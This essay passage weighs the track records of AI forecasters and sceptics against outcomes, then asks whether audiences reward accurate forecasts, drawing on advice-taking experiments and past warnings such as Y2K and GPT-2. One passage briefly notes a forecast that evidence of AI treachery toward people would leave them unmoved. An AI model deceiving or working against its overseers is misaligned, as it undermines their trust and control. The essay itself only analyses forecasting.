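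Christiano had written that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to around 40%. The outcome therefore gave him more evidence about AI than about Yudkowsky. Outsiders also can't learn much from it about AI risk advocates as a group, since both men worked on preventing AI catastrophes.

### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". It predicted enormous spending on computing, a race between the United States and China, and a government project to build AGI. Two volunteers published scorecards of its predictions in 2026, and both relied heavily on Anthropic's model Claude for the research.

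After two years, three of Aschenbrenner's eight main predictions were on course: AI models were overtaking college graduates across much knowledge work, and computing power and algorithms were each improving about threefold a year. Investment had exceeded his projections. AGI by 2027 and the government project were still open, and it was too early to grade the predictions about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence.

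Aschenbrenner's clear mistake was about open models, which anyone can download. He expected them to fade, leaving American companies with a lasting lead if they guarded their secrets. In mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were perhaps three to six months behind the leading proprietary ones. The very best models are still proprietary, but Aschenbrenner wanted to lock down the laboratories to keep rivals from having such AI at all, and a delay of a few months doesn't achieve that.

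His revenue forecast shows why grading a forecast early can mislead. He had sketched AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In March 2026 the most generous count was about $60 billion, and the forecast looked like his worst miss. By July, according to figures Todd cites, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. Someone who takes the forecast to mean a single company's revenue would still mark it wrong.

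### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

Surveys are a better test than essays because everyone answers the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI's future. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and, in October 2026, compared forecasts from it and elsewhere with what had happened.

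A separate survey, which the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025, comes closer to testing the forecasts of people who worry about AI risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of the survey's 421 participants. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

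Some of the questions concern benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of competitive programming problems. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task the model can complete with a given success rate, here 80%. Task length is measured by the hours a human expert would need. Annualised revenue is what a company would take in over a full year at its current rate.

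| Question | Forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest group: 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score on hard problems, end of 2026 | LEAP experts: 14%; Todd: 23% | At least 33%, reached soon after the survey |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3; Todd: 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
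| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest group: $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Nearly all the errors in the table are underestimates of progress. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, that AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders were the main group to overestimate it. Even they were not far off. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18.

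The coding forecasts missed by the widest margin. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert, answering in late 2025, didn't expect AI to score 33% on a set of 15 hard problems until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score almost immediately. That meant solving only five problems, so a few lucky solutions could have raised the score a lot. Todd gives an even higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025.

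General forecasting skill may still be useful for AI, despite superforecasters' poor showing. They also predicted the slowest progress of any group in a 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, but they seem to have adjusted since. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their median date for AI reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours as 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Over nine months, they also raised their estimate of AI's eventual importance by about twice as much as the experts did. A listener choosing between the two groups in 2026 would have less reason to prefer the experts than the earlier scores suggest.

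Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd had misread percentages. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, so scores on a benchmark can appear stuck near zero shortly before models master it.

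Todd's comparison is informal. It mostly compares median forecasts with outcomes, without a scoring rule, and Todd was one of the forecasters being judged. The questions also aren't independent, since anyone who guessed in 2025 that the faster trend would continue would have done well on most of them. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 might be too high, which would be a useful exception to that pattern.

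The AI Digest group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. Todd, answering at least half a year later, expected a lower score even for the end of 2026, and was still more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys may have shown people different starting scores. The AI Digest group was also close on a test of machine-learning research (a forecast of 1.1 against an actual 1.13), a little too high on routine programming (88% against 81%) and much too low on cybersecurity (62% against 82%).

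The group did worse outside the benchmarks. Its median member guessed only about half the actual revenue, and expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, when the true figure was about 0.6%. Members who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better overall than those who expected it later, so the group's good benchmark forecasts don't favour the more urgent view. AI Digest found most participants through its newsletter and posts on X, so they may have forecast well because they follow AI closely rather than because they worry about it.

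Even the best forecasters in this community have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress. Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, published ten predictions in January 2026, giving five an 80% chance of coming true that year and five harder ones a 20% chance. That August, Cotra assessed them with help from two AI models in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), and found that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected overall. Progress was furthest ahead of expectations in mathematics, but AI was still nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, which Cotra had given a 20% chance.

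### The mathematics nobody expected

AI researchers made the largest error in the record. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 of them, all published at leading conferences, estimated when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 AI appears to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

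AI researchers made an error of that size on a question about their own field, so listeners should be wary of the argument that AI can't be close because most researchers think it is far away. On this question, Gwern seems to have been right to complain in 2020 that AI researchers had "no coherent model of how AI progress happens" and didn't learn from failed predictions.

Advocates can't claim much credit, though. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. If a typical researcher would have said 1%, the outcome favours Todd by 7 to 1, but Todd still calls the forecast "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted it in July 2025, but few others did.

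### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Hinton made the most famous wrong forecast in the other direction. In 2016, years before he became known for warning about AI, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed, since the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, an increase of 17%, and there is still a shortage.

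Hinton forecast how well AI would read scans, but the scorecard grades him on how many radiologists have jobs. AI could beat doctors at reading scans without replacing them, because of regulation or because doctors also do other work. Still, Hinton was a leading expert on the technology but evidently not on hospitals, and anyone who followed the practical conclusion he drew from his forecast would have made the shortage worse.

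A more recent miss came from Amodei, the Anthropic chief executive, whom Yudkowsky had once held up as a model of foresight. In 2025 Amodei forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code. AI Forecast Ledger gives this a target date of 2025 and marks it as missed. That verdict is reasonable for code in general, but a forecast like this needs to specify whose code it covers, because AI could write 90% of the code inside an AI company years before it did so everywhere else.

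The same scorecard records misses for Elon Musk, who expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, it counted one as correct, the Olympiad result to which Yudkowsky had given a 16% chance. This record can be consistent with Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, because AI Forecast Ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions and marks them as hit or missed, while Todd looks at how late they were. An executive whose predictions were always nine months too early would miss almost every time on the scorecard but still be a useful guide.

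### The sceptics' record

People who said that AI progress would disappoint should face the same tests. Dan Luu, a software engineer who claims no strong position for or against AI, examined the critic Ed Zitron because people often cite him as someone who has checked the numbers. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that firms like Google and Microsoft were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been*, Luu compares these claims with the companies' accounts. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Over the same periods, revenue rose 15% and 23% at Google's parent company, and 17% and 18% at Microsoft.

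"Dying" has no deadline, so a defender could say that Meta hasn't died yet, as Luu acknowledges. That defence would make the statement untestable, and an advocate who defended a prediction of doom this way would deserve no credit either. The claim that the companies had run out of growth can be tested, and it was wrong. Luu also found Zitron's reasoning poor. For example, Zitron inferred Meta's decline from an outside firm's estimates of Facebook's traffic, although Meta's own figures showed no such fall.

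Marcus has a better record on some questions. He pointed out in 2022 that not a single radiologist had lost their job to AI, despite Hinton's forecast. But the same article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", made him notorious among AI enthusiasts as its title looked worse over time. In *Deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus (2024) replies that the article was about why scaling would not be enough for general intelligence, and that "immense progress" since then doesn't refute this. That may be a fair reading of the article, but it means that no benchmark result short of AGI could count against the claim, and people don't agree on what AGI is.

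Marcus did badly when he did make a checkable claim. He called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction about mathematics "pure fantasy", but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

Sceptics were right that AI would not transform the economy by 2026, but so were Kokotajlo and most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison. This therefore gives the sceptics no advantage.

### How much of this belongs to the advocates

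Most of the correct forecasts here follow from the same belief that AI models would keep improving as companies spent more on them. Gwern based this belief on OpenAI's published curves, Kokotajlo partly on Cotra's trends, and Aschenbrenner on the growth in computing power. They could have reached it without thinking AI was dangerous. Schmidt and the company leaders made similarly accurate forecasts, and some of them had products to sell.

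Predicting that AI progress would stay on trend still took judgement, and most experts got it wrong. Kokotajlo told Collier that over the past decade "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked", and Collier, a moderate by temperament, agreed. People who warn about AI risk were among the minority who took the trend seriously when doing so looked foolish, and they deserve credit for getting that one large question right.

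A smaller number of Kokotajlo's correct predictions required more than extrapolating a curve. He predicted that models would work in "bureaucracies", that Washington would restrict chip exports, and that evidence of AI treachery would leave people unmoved. The last of these is the closest the record comes to a successful forecast about risk itself. But the predictions about propaganda, open models and cautious technology companies, which all depended on how people and institutions would behave, failed.

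The advocates' record is therefore strong evidence for trusting them over someone who has kept saying that AI is about to stall. It is much weaker evidence for trusting them over an AI executive who expected the same progress and thinks it will turn out well, because the advocates and the executive both gave high probabilities to the same events.

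## Whether audiences reward accurate forecasters

A good record helps an advocate only if people notice it and trust the advocate more because of it. In laboratory experiments, people readily place more trust in accurate advisers when someone tells them whether the advice was right. They do so much less when they have to give something up to check, and checking an AI forecast takes work. Outside the laboratory, the clearest example of an AI forecasting record earning trust comes from a writer who had known the forecasters for years.

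### When listeners can see who was right

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each guess, a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-length picture gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level. Participants could then revise their guess before learning the true weight. Some advisers were right about all of the first five photographs and others were wrong about all five. Within each group, some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%.

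Accuracy made the most difference. Participants gave accurate advisers an average credibility rating of 3.84 and inaccurate ones 2.53, a gap of about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Participants then saw five more photographs with advice that was always correct, but received no feedback. People whose adviser had been right earlier moved 84% of the way from their own guess to the adviser's, compared with 54% for people whose adviser had been wrong. The trust carried over to new questions, although these were of the same kind as the earlier ones.

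Confident advisers scored higher than unconfident ones when they were accurate (4.00 against 3.67) and lower when they were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84). Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, had also found that people lost more credibility for a mistake if they had been confident. The British Psychological Society (BPS) describes one of their experiments, in which people read testimony from two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one more. When they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about something else that day, they believed the unconfident one more.

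In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) concluded from two further experiments with opposing witnesses that people's credibility depends on whether they had good reason to be as sure as they were. Judging this takes some sophistication. According to *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, which reports four experiments, adults found badly calibrated informants less credible, but children of five and six did not.

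These results favour premise 2. *Forecasting* (2020), a wide review of forecasting research, also favours it, reporting that people are more influenced by credibility they have experienced than by credibility they presume. But the experiments gave people clear answers within seconds or minutes. Someone who read an essay about AI in 2021 had to wait years for the answers, and graders still disagree about some of them.

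### When checking takes effort

In a second experiment, Sah and colleagues tested what happens when feedback is harder to get. They gave 377 people five photographs each. One group learned after every photograph how close the adviser had been, another never did, and a third could find out by giving up one lottery ticket, which was a lot because a perfect answer earned only two. The table shows how far participants moved, on average, from their own guess towards the adviser's.

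| Feedback on the adviser | Accurate and inaccurate advisers | Confident and unconfident advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 82% and 53% | 72% and 63% (not significant) |
| One lottery ticket | No significant difference | 77% and 54% |
| None | 77% and 79% (not significant) | 93% and 60% |

Participants who got free feedback followed the advisers who were right, while those who got none couldn't tell who was right and followed the advisers who sounded sure. The group that could buy feedback behaved more like the group with none, since 56% of them never bought any. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one, although it would have been more useful to discover a confident adviser's mistake.

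Most people who hear a warning about AI are in a similar position to the second or third group. A volunteer needed about an hour to grade Kokotajlo's 2021 essay even roughly, and a careful reader would also have to find out what other people were predicting at the time. Few voters or ministers will do that. Advocates can make checking easier by publishing a short list of their old forecasts and the outcomes, but readers then have to trust the advocate's choice of forecasts.

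Some research suggests that people can prefer confident advisers even when they see how accurate the advice was. *Being An Expert Doesn’t Make You Look Like An Expert. This Does* (2011) reprints New Scientist's account of an earlier experiment by Moore, in which volunteers guessed weights and bought advice from one of four others over eight rounds. Buyers forgave a poor record if the adviser was confident. Moore argued that competition for buyers can push advisers to exaggerate more and more.

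Sah and colleagues also discuss a 2004 study by Price and Stone, whose participants compared two advisers on the stock market. The advisers always agreed on the direction and were right 18 times out of 24, but one gave probabilities about 15 points more extreme. Participants preferred that adviser. This seems to me closer to AI forecasting than the photographs are. Many people correctly expected AI to keep improving, and an audience that checks only the direction may give the most credit to whoever exaggerated.

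### Judging advisers by agreement

People who can't check an adviser's answers may compare them with their own. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested this by having people judge which of two briefly shown boxes held more dots and then hear an adviser's opinion. Their first experiment had 46 participants, and the half who got no feedback could still tell better advisers from worse ones. The researchers' explanation is that people lower their opinion of an adviser who disagrees with them, especially when they feel sure of their own answer.

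This works when the listener is usually right. Suppose that a listener answers a fraction *a* of yes-or-no questions correctly, an adviser answers a fraction *b* correctly, and their errors are independent. They then agree on a fraction

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

of the questions. A listener who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 66% of questions and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%, so agreement correctly favours the better adviser, though by less than it should. But a listener who is right only 30% of the time will agree with the better adviser on 34% of questions and with the worse one on 46%.

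To someone who kept expecting AI to stall, more accurate forecasters would have seemed more wrong until that person looked at the outcomes. People who make the same mistakes also tend to agree with each other and take the agreement as a sign of reliability. This can happen among AI risk advocates as easily as among their critics, so trust within either group is weak evidence that its members deserve it.

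### Why fame is a poor sign of accuracy

Tetlock's 20-year study of political experts suggests that the best-known forecasters are not among the best, as they ought to be if audiences rewarded accuracy. In the economist John Kay's summary, the study covered 30,000 predictions from 300 experts, and the more famous the expert, the worse the forecasts. Tetlock makes a slightly narrower claim, quoted in The New Atlantis, that experts in demand were "more overconfident" than their obscure colleagues.

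The relationship is also fairly weak. In *Expert political judgment*, Tetlock (2006) reports that experts who habitually weighed one consideration against another were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). The second correlation means that this style of thinking accounts for about 8% of the variation in prominence, so many experts did not fit the pattern.

Tetlock thinks cause and effect run in both directions. Overconfident experts are more quotable, so journalists call them more often, and they may also seek attention more. He relates this to a distinction between hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea and are easier to put on television, and foxes, who draw on many small ideas. In an article for The Jerusalem Post, Tetlock calls "boom and doom pundits" the most reliable over-claimers, a description that fits prominent people on both sides of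 the AI debate.

In *Tackling Tetlock*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock made experts in general look worse than they are by choosing unusually hard and disputed questions. This is a fair response to the charge that experts barely beat random guessing, but it does less to explain why prominent experts were more overconfident than the rest.

AI may be an exception, because one big idea, that scaling would continue, was right for years. But Musk got the same attention, as did Hinton's forecast about radiologists. An advocate's fame therefore doesn't show that the public has noticed their accuracy.

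### Writers and peers

Matthews, the journalist who regretted his 2015 article, gives direct evidence that an accurate record can earn trust. He published his change of mind on the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 April 2026, explaining that two rules of thumb had led him to dismiss people in 2015 who were right. He had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He had also distrusted any argument that required many leaps of imagination.

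At the end of 2024, Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, made predictions about AI in 2025. Matthews calls them "very, very accurate", except that they underestimated revenue. He also notes that Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and that companies were on course to spend $650 billion to $700 billion that year. Citing a retrospective, he says that most of Aschenbrenner's predictions turned out right.

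The technology's success alone could have changed his mind about AI without changing his mind about these people. His account suggests that their forecasts contributed to his trust in them, but he was also impressed by their later achievements, such as Chris Olah's work on understanding what happens inside AI models, and by their willingness to stake their careers on AI. He also trusts a whole community, including some people who started working on AI safety only after 2015, so an individual advocate may benefit from other people's forecasts.

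One reader who replied to Matthews accepted that the community had been right about where AI was heading but, unlike several others in the discussion, doubted that it had done much to make AI safer. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj argues that being right may have led some members of the community to do harm. Christiano and Amodei helped invent the training method that turned language models into useful assistants, and people from the same movement worked out early how predictably models improve with size. That finding made it less risky for companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models. All this might have happened anyway, as henryaj concedes.

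The objection matters for trust because a forecasting record is evidence of ability, but people deciding whether to follow someone's advice also care about that person's judgement and motives. Someone could believe all of Amodei's predictions and still not want him to decide what to do about them. When a person uses a warning to argue for a particular policy, these doubts could cancel much of the benefit of having been right.

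### Investors

Aschenbrenner's essay clearly helped him raise money. In July 2024, a month after publishing it, he started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. Fortune (2026) calls the essay the fund's "launching pad" and names among its first backers the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the founders of the payments company Stripe, Patrick and John Collison. The fund had reached $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Sharon Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (2025).

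But the earliest investors can hardly have been rewarding the essay's accuracy, since almost none of its predictions could have come true yet. Aschenbrenner had also never managed money. Presumably they were persuaded by his argument, or by him. One investor told Fortune (2025) that the pitch was based on the enormous effect AGI would have on the world economy. This is evidence that a bold and detailed forecast can attract support, which is useful to an advocate but is a different claim from premise 2.

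Later investors had a record to look at, but it was a record of returns. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports that the fund had gained more than 1,000% since it began and held $45 billion at its peak in July 2026. Then chip stocks fell. The fund had borrowed heavily and had to sell its leveraged holdings at a discount. Within days it was down to about $10 billion. Less than a week earlier, according to The Decoder, Aschenbrenner had reported a 439% return for the first half of the year and asked investors for more money.

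The collapse of Aschenbrenner's fund is weak evidence about whether his AI forecasts were right. Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, argues that fortunes depend more on how an investor structures a trade, including its size, timing and borrowing, than on being right. The fund's earlier gains were therefore poor evidence of forecasting skill too, and critics had called Aschenbrenner more lucky than smart. In November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that he was exploring plans to rebuild the fund. If investors return, it will be hard to tell whether they trust his view of AI or are attracted by the earlier gains.

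### Officials

By 2025 Aschenbrenner was also holding private discussions with policymakers, Fortune reports, and Goldman's article describes his influence as reaching Washington. The meetings show that officials were willing to listen, but that may have been because he was a former OpenAI employee, was a rich investor or had written an essay widely read in Silicon Valley, and none of these reasons depends on his predictions having come true.

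Better evidence would be a case where an official heard the same argument from two people and gave more weight to the one with the better record, or changed position after reviewing old forecasts. Sacks's response to GPT-5 shows that at least one official was willing to hold an apparently wrong forecast against the advocates, but not that he would have given them credit for an accurate one.

Officials also have their own credibility to protect. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) ran an experiment in which a leader knew more than the followers about the likely returns on a joint investment and could recommend that everyone invest. Leaders sometimes held back advice that might have been profitable to stay believable. A minister who privately trusts an AI forecaster might likewise say nothing, for fear of looking foolish if the forecast failed.

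### The public

A poll of people's feelings about AI doesn't necessarily measure whether they trust the people who forecast it. Around the start of 2026, the pollster David Shor found that optimists about AI led pessimists by about four percentage points, with 24% of people unsure. Concern may have risen since, but pollsters ask different questions, so comparing their results is a poor way to measure a trend.

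Even a clear rise in concern about AI would not show that people trust the forecasters more. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI and can see how quickly it has improved. Others worry about their jobs. Films such as *The Terminator* had made hostile AI familiar decades before these forecasts. Someone could therefore tell a pollster that AI threatens human survival without having heard of Kokotajlo, or while considering him unreliable.

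A survey could test directly whether accurate forecasts earn trust by showing everyone the same warning and telling a random half about its author's earlier accurate forecasts. The difference in belief between the two halves would measure how much credibility those forecasts added. A third group could also read about the author's failed forecasts, since real audiences will hear about those from opponents.

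Few people outside the advocates' own circle take them seriously, and wennerberg blames the way they talk. Hubinger mentioned the chance of human extinction as if it were a fun fact, and Shlegeris put his warning in the middle of a long, carefully qualified post. Most people who believed such things would be frantic, so the advocates' calm makes them seem not to believe their own warnings. By contrast, nobody doubts the sincerity of the protesters from the group Stop AI who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates.

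The complaint points to a difficulty for advocates who hope to win trust through forecasting. Good forecasters qualify their claims carefully and give exact percentages, which impresses people who track their accuracy but can sound like a lack of conviction to anyone who has never seen their record. Sincerity doesn't make anyone right, though, and wennerberg also describes the protesters as seeming a little mad.

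## What counts as a failed warning

An advocate who warns of a catastrophe that doesn't come looks wrong, and premise 3 holds only if advocates lose less trust from such apparent failures than they gain from accurate forecasts. In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said people had begun to discount AI safety advocates' predictions "because systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". But a warning may not be followed by harm for several reasons, some of which don't reflect badly on the person who gave it.

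### Four reasons why nothing happens

Suppose an engineer warns that a bridge might collapse, and a year later it is still standing.

| Kind of warning | What really happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The bridge was sound and nobody repaired it | An inspection finds no serious damage |
| Right but early | The bridge was failing and collapses two years later | The collapse itself, or damage that keeps growing |
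| Heeded | The town repaired the bridge in time | Similar bridges that nobody repaired collapse |
| Small probability | The bridge had a 5% chance of collapsing that year, as the engineer said | About one in 20 such warnings comes true |

If an engineer warns that a bridge has a small chance of collapsing, and it stays up without anyone intervening, the warning is strictly a false alarm too, even though the engineer made no mistake. People who see only that the bridge is standing can't tell these cases apart, and an engineer who was wrong can claim any of the more flattering explanations.

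Likelihood ratios show how much trust a person should lose for a warning of this kind. If the engineer gave a collapse a 5% chance and a critic gave it 0.1%, a year without a collapse favours the critic by only about 1.05 to 1. It would take 14 such misses, on unrelated bridges, to double the odds in the critic's favour, whereas one collapse would favour the engineer by 50 to 1.

An advocate who gives human extinction a 10% chance within a decade, roughly Hubinger's figure, would lose little credibility if the decade passed safely. The outcome would favor a forecaster who had given extinction no chance by only about 1.1 to 1. For an advocate who had said 90%, the ratio would be about 10 to 1. Neither advocate could be credited with a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would survive it, so their public record on this question can contain only misses.

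### When a warning is worth giving

In the fable, the boy who cried wolf was lying. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, points out that people now use the phrase for anyone who raises an alarm about something that turns out fine, even once. She thinks this is a bad way to judge a lookout. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to prevent one such loss.

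To see where the number comes from, let *C* be the cost of a warning, including whatever people do in response, and *L* the loss if the harm happens. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, and suppose for now that a warning always prevents it. Warning then costs *C* every time, while silence costs *p* × *L* on average. A warning is worth giving when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

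If *L* is 100 times *C*, the threshold is 1%. A village that responds at exactly 1% responds an average of 100 times for each real wolf and breaks even. A boy who warns only when the chance is 2% makes the village better off, yet no wolf comes after 98% of his warnings. If his warnings are independent, the chance that no wolf comes after any of the first 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and most villages would have replaced him by then. Grace would rather people kept detailed records of warnings and scored them.

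The simple rule assumes that people respond and that responding works. Let *a* be the chance that they respond, *R* the cost of the response, *e* the share of the loss it prevents, and *k* the cost of speaking up. The condition becomes

*a* × (*e* × *p* × *L* − *R*) > *k*

A false alarm today may lower *a* next time, which is the point of the fable. Grace's 99 false alarms are worthwhile only if the villagers still respond to the hundredth alarm, so the argument depends on how much trust each false alarm destroys.

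The rule also ignores who bears the cost. An advocate can call for a pause in AI development at little personal expense, while companies and their customers pay for it. And when the loss is human extinction, *L* is so large that even a one-in-a-million chance might pass the test. Opponents can use the same arithmetic, for example by warning that a pause would let a dictator build the most powerful AI first. People can't settle that dispute with the formula unless they agree on the probabilities. The rule also compares warning only with silence, when a cheaper response might have been enough. The argument over the year 2000 computer bug was mainly about whether a cheaper response would have been enough.

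### The year 2000 bug

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion preparing, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, argues that repairs were a large part of the reason the Y2K bug caused so little disruption. Thomas had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the bug, so he knew the subject well and had a stake in the answer. Some of his best evidence comes from tests. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear plant set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Chrysler ran the same test at a car factory, and the security system wouldn't let anybody in or out. At least one serious fault escaped the repairs. A program used in nine British hospitals began miscalculating women's ages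 in January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

The economist John Quiggin argued in the Australian press before 2000 that fears about the Y2K bug were overblown. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) grants that the repairs prevented some minor problems but thinks most of the money was wasted. Italy, whose official committee on the bug first met in February 1999, did not suffer much, and neither did Eastern Europe, which did almost nothing to prepare. Many small American firms apparently just fixed things when they broke, and they did not suffer much either.

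Quiggin thinks people could have known this in advance. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999 and 65% afterwards. Since nobody had reported a failure in a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. That inference is a little hasty, because accounting software might work in 1999 while a factory controller could still fail in 2000. But three weeks before 2000 began, Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, also gave "reasons not to panic" after examining the systems at Cambridge University, whose 150 or so departments and colleges resemble a broad sample of smaller businesses.

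Thomas replies that latecomers benefited from everyone else's work. Suppliers had already corrected their products, and automated tools had cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. The Conversation makes the same point about software patches that suppliers distributed worldwide. Italy also did some work of its own, and by one estimate spent $97 per telephone line in 1999, about half the American figure of $195. Quiggin answers that if waiting for other countries' fixes worked so well, Australia should have waited too. That may be true, but somebody had to pay for the first tools.

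The evidence suggests that warnings about the bug were right about some systems and false alarms about others. Engineers at the Swedish plant saw the failure happen before they fixed it, which is about the best evidence possible for a warning that was heeded. No similar evidence supports the predictions of general collapse, and Thomas admits that consultants, suppliers and headline writers exaggerated the threat.

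In a survey soon afterwards, 63% of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers thought the problem had been mostly hype. Thomas complains that people now cite the episode as a reason to ignore experts on climate change. Health officials faced similar complaints after the swine flu warnings of 1976 and 2009. Yet Quiggin found that individuals faced almost no penalty for overstating the danger. A manager who did nothing and then suffered a failure could expect lawsuits, while one who overspent could say that the spending had worked. False alarms can therefore damage a field's reputation without harming the people who raised them.

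Thomas and Quiggin could argue about Italy, but if an AI system threatened every country at once and precautions stopped it, there would be no unprotected country to compare with the rest.

### Warnings about AI models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the misuses it feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and spam, and admitted it was "not sure" that withholding the full model was "the right decision". It then released larger versions in stages. When it released the full model that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but until then the public had only had the smaller versions.

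OpenAI warned that GPT-2 could be used for spam and fake news, not that it would cause a catastrophe, though critics still cite it as the model that was supposedly too dangerous to release. This seems to have been a modest risk that did not materialize with GPT-2 itself. The warning was partly right about language models in general, but early. OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that the problems of large models would grow, and machine-written spam is now common, though the large volume of AI propaganda that Kokotajlo expected has mostly not appeared.

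OpenAI lost some credibility anyway, mainly because of how it presented the decision. The digital rights group EFF criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also released a language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was a more ambitious warning. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. No laboratory paused, and Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected it to stop them. Companies have since trained several more generations of models, so a pause can't be the reason that no catastrophe has happened.

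Whether the letter was a false alarm depends on what its signatories believed. Those who thought the next generation of systems would probably be disastrous were wrong, but those who wanted time to prepare for much later systems have not been refuted. Asking for a pause implies only a belief that its expected benefits outweigh its drawbacks, which can be true even if disaster is very unlikely, as long as the disaster would be bad enough. But many readers probably, and understandably, took a call for an immediate worldwide halt as a claim of immediate danger.

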